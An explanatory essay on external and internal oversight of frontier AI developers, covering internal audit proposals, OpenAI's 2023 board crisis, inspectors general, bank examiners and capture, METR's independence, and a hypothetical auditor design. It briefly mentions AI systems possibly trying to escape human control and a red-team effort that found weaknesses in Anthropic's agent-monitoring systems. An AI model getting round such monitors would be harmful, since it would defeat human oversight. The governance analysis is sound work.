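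## How far government experience carries over to AI developers

Several researchers want to copy offices that governments and large companies already have, so that oversight of AI developers depends on more than voluntary arrangements.

### Auditors who report to the board

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks whether the company's risk management works. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that AI developers should set one up too, since none of the leading ones appeared to have one.

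Schuett's argument starts with the directors, who are legally responsible for overseeing risk. Most of them work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. In Tirole's terms, the board is the principal and the executives are the agents. A chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would assess how reliable that estimate is. The head of audit would report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to the chief executive.

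The people who build a model often also test it, so they have a reason to play down worrying results. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and ask why the company had not tested for certain abilities. They could also check whether the company keeps its promise to pause development when its safeguards fall short. Because a pause is so expensive, everyone involved has a strong incentive to decide the safeguards are good enough. Employees could bring concerns to the auditors, who could take them to the board without sending sensitive information outside the company.

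The auditors could not stop a release themselves. Schuett also admits that audits cause delay, that executives usually find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. He thinks governments will eventually need to regulate developers and may have to require internal audit.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it goes out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Rules about who makes decisions change slowly, so an audit of them stays useful for longer. By the paper's figures, major models come out roughly every 110 days,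 so an auditor who looked at models once a year would see about one release in three.

They see advantages in a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The head could see the most secret material and give the specialists only what each task needs, perhaps in a secure room or for a limited time. They accept that in-house auditors are less independent than outsiders, and that wider access increases the risk of leaks.

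Internal audit can work only if the board wants to know the truth and can act on it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but couldn't make the decision last, and he was reinstated within a week.

### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI's directors had a very strong legal position when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. They ran the non-profit that controlled the company, they had no duty to put investors' profits first, and four of the six had voted for the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

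At the time, though, the directors explained very little. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many of the signers stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, although loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision probably mattered too.

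A law firm that the new board hired reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. It also concluded that his conduct had not required his dismissal. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have changed anything. They might have given the directors documented findings to show the staff, but they couldn't have stopped the staff from leaving. The directors had the power to remove Altman, but they had few supporters who could make it hard to bring him back.

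### An inspector general for a state AI project

A government might decide to develop the most advanced AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States could do this more safely, without recommending that it do so. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

Under this proposal, Congress would create a civilian AGI board of technical experts with the power to approve or forbid larger training runs and the internal use of new models. One precedent is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, with no more than three from the same party. The Energy Department must give it access and answer its recommendations, but may reject them. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, and the riskiest decisions would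 need more than a simple majority.

A special inspector general would check whether the project followed its own safety rules and whether those rules worked. Congress has set up similar offices for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout. The office would have an inspector general's usual rights to see records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run, but more senior people would have to approve a longer halt.

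Hastings-Woodhouse admits that existing inspectors general and the GAO probably lack the expertise for this work, and that people disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic risks from AI. Nobody has a well-established way to estimate those risks. The law protecting contractors' staff requires whistleblowers to show a "substantial and specific danger", which they might also struggle to do.

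American experience since 2025 suggests a more basic problem, that the president could control both the project and the people checking it. If the project belonged to the Defense Department, the secretary could halt some of the inspector general's inquiries on national security grounds, and the president could dismiss the inspector general, as Trump dismissed Robert Storch. The president might also be able to dismiss the board's members at will, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court would probably regard the power to block a government project as executive power.

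### What bank examiners can do

A private developer is easier to oversee in one respect, because the state has authority over it. Banks are the nearest precedent. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who work inside some banks. The newsletter writer Gyges considers this comparison badly misleading in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), and the two groups' legal powers do differ greatly.

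American bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the biggest banks all year. Examiners have a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs the examiners can go to prison for up to five years. If they find serious problems, their agency can order the bank to change its practices, ban executives from banking and impose fines that can exceed $2 million a day. Fees from banks fund some regulators, but a bank that dislikes a report must still pay its fee.

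The law also tries to limit favours by making senior examiners who leave the government wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

Bank examiners have less freedom than METR to publish what they find. Their reports and ratings are secret, and a bank may not publish them either, so the public must trust the regulator to act on them.

### How examiners get captured

William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why the bank's supervisors had not done more before the 2008 financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described an organisation that deferred too much to banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, who often pushed them towards a consensus that weakened their findings. One person told Beim that capture set in within three weeks. Beim recommended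 hiring experts who would speak up.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 and assigned her to its team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and fired her in May 2012 because she refused. She had secretly made about 46 hours of recordings of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* used in reports in 2014. In one, the head of the team called a Goldman deal "legal but shady".

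The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her for her performance. Goldman said it did have a policy. Segarra sued and lost. The judge held that the law protected only employees who reported possible breaches of laws or regulations, and that the guidance she relied on was advisory. The ruling didn't decide who was right about Goldman. The recordings support Beim's description of examiners who hesitated to confront a bank, but they come from one team over a few months.

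Segarra's own managers could dismiss her, even though Goldman could not. An examiner can do little with legal powers over a bank if her superiors don't want them used. The Federal Reserve reached a related conclusion after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, when it found that its own supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

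Regulators try to prevent capture by moving lead examiners to another bank after about five years, for the reason Gu Yanwu gave for short tours of inspection. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied another kind of rotation, in which federal and state agencies take turns examining the same bank on a preset schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Because the bank and the rules stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the choice of examiner affects the result. The researchers linked the state examiners' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a shortage of resources, and found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained it.

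Keeping examiners far from the banks they supervise also has drawbacks. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that banks took on more debt and became riskier after their regulator closed its nearby field office. Rotating examiners therefore seems a better remedy for capture than distance.

### Where the comparison with banks weakens

Bank examiners can measure a bank against detailed rules, such as how much capital it must hold, but AI evaluators have few such rules. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Evaluators have to rely heavily on judgement, and outsiders can't easily tell a lenient judgement from an honest one.

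A developer also has no legislature as a second overseer. An inspector general whom the agency head ignores can write to Congress, whose members may have their own reasons to help. An evaluator whom the company ignores can appeal to its board or publish what the contract allows. When a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report, the company declined.

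Government procedures are slow compared with AI development. Joseph Cuffari, the inspector general for homeland security, had waited eleven months for access to a database when he complained to Congress. At the pace Gomez and colleagues describe, the AI industry would release about three major models in that time.

All of these problems would be smaller if a state required by law what companies now volunteer. The state could give evaluators a right to enter, set their fees and punish anyone who obstructed them. *Slaughter* would not prevent it from protecting a company's internal auditor from dismissal, since the auditor does not use the president's power. In this respect a developer is more like the Gujarat factories and the Italian town halls, which had no control over the new auditing rules, than like a president who can dismiss the watchdog.

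But the state has to want accurate reports. A government that relies on a developer for military systems or economic growth might prefer not to hear that the developer's best model is unsafe. Its examiners might then hold back bad news even if the law stayed the same, as Beim found can happen.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges answers the question in the title with "No." The most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

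The next objections are about size and money. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from developers, but Gyges thinks the free use of their models is worth millions of dollars. METR also received 10 million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR but concedes there is no proof.

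Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time, and METR's staff know this could happen if they become too troublesome. Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

METR's best answer to doubts about its independence is its published work, which includes the concerns it raised in November about Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR, one of its employees also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have published these criticisms.

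The objection about money also looks weaker now. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times the RAND grant, though the total doesn't show how many donors have a stake in AI companies. METR had also disclaimed the role of auditor long before Amodei made the banking comparison. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

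This reply doesn't resolve the problem. Despite its criticism, METR agreed with Anthropic in each of these reviews that the risk was low, and outsiders can't properly check that judgement. METR has also admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected its first joint assessment of several developers. It let companies withdraw quietly and wrote that it had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. This evidence supports Gyges better than the friendships do, because it concerns what METR did and not only whom its staff know.

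Gyges is right that METR can't check Anthropic as a regulator can check a bank. But METR gives the public information it would not otherwise get, which is worth having even from a source that isn't fully independent. METR should also follow Gyges's suggestion to pay an accounting firm for a public review of METR's conflicts of interest, which would be cheap.

### A design for one developer

A hypothetical developer has 3,000 employees and annual revenue of 10 billion dollars, and releases a major new model every four months. The legislature requires it to have a chief auditor and outside evaluators, and creates a small regulator to supervise them. The details below are illustrative, and none of the researchers above proposed this exact arrangement.

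The regulator names three candidates for chief auditor, and the company's independent directors choose one. If they have not chosen within sixty days, the regulator chooses. The deadline exists because the American commission that should have recommended a new head for the GAO never met, and nobody could force it to. For each major model, the regulator also picks outside evaluators by lot, as Italy does for its municipal auditors. Drawing lots works less well for AI because Italy had plenty of accountants, while only a handful of organisations can test advanced AI, and many of their staff know each other and the developers.

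The chief auditor serves a single seven-year term. Only an independent tribunal can remove the auditor early, and only for incapacity or proven misconduct. It must decide within sixty days, and the auditor keeps working in the meantime unless the tribunal orders a suspension. These rules would prevent what happened in Sierra Leone, where the government kept Lara Taylor-Pearce out of her office for three years before parliament voted on her removal. But timidity isn't misconduct, so the company could be left with a useless auditor for seven years.

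The auditor and evaluators get read-only logins to the same test results, training records and monitoring systems that the company's safety staff use. The company must explain any refusal of access in writing within two working days, and a technically trained judge rules within a week. The company may not release the model concerned until the judge rules. It would therefore lose sales by delaying, whereas the Department of Homeland Security lost nothing by making Cuffari wait. The weakness of this arrangement is that thieves could use each extra login to get in. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes no sensitive information was exposed.

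A levy of 0.2 per cent on revenue of 10 billion dollars raises 20 million dollars a year. The money goes into a fund that the regulator controls, like the central pool in Gujarat, and the law requires its automatic release on the first day of the year. The White House could withhold money from the American inspectors general's council in 2025 because no such rule existed. If each specialist costs 500,000 dollars including equipment, the levy pays for 40 people. A hostile legislature could still cut this funding, as Taiwan's cut the Control Yuan's budget. The specialists could also probably earn more at the company, and might hope to work there.

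The auditor would publish a report on every major model before its release. The company could ask to remove secrets, but the regulator would decide, and a few legislators from both the government and the opposition would receive the full text. A fixed date would prevent delays like the two years that most members of the congressional intelligence committees waited to read John Helgerson's report on CIA interrogations. If the company did not deal with a serious finding within twenty working days, the regulator could issue a binding order, much as South Africa's Auditor-General can. The public would still have to trust people who have seen evidence it can't see, and every additional reader would make a leak more likely.

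Outside support is the hardest part to design. The auditor would testify twice a year to a committee with an opposition chair, like Britain's Public Accounts Committee, and publish a list of the company's refusals. To avoid relying only on legislators, who did little for the American inspectors general dismissed in 2025, the auditor would also brief insurers and large customers, such as hospitals and banks, which could lose money if a model failed. However, customers also want the newest model as soon as possible. The company's employees would be the best-informed supporters, but many would own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive.
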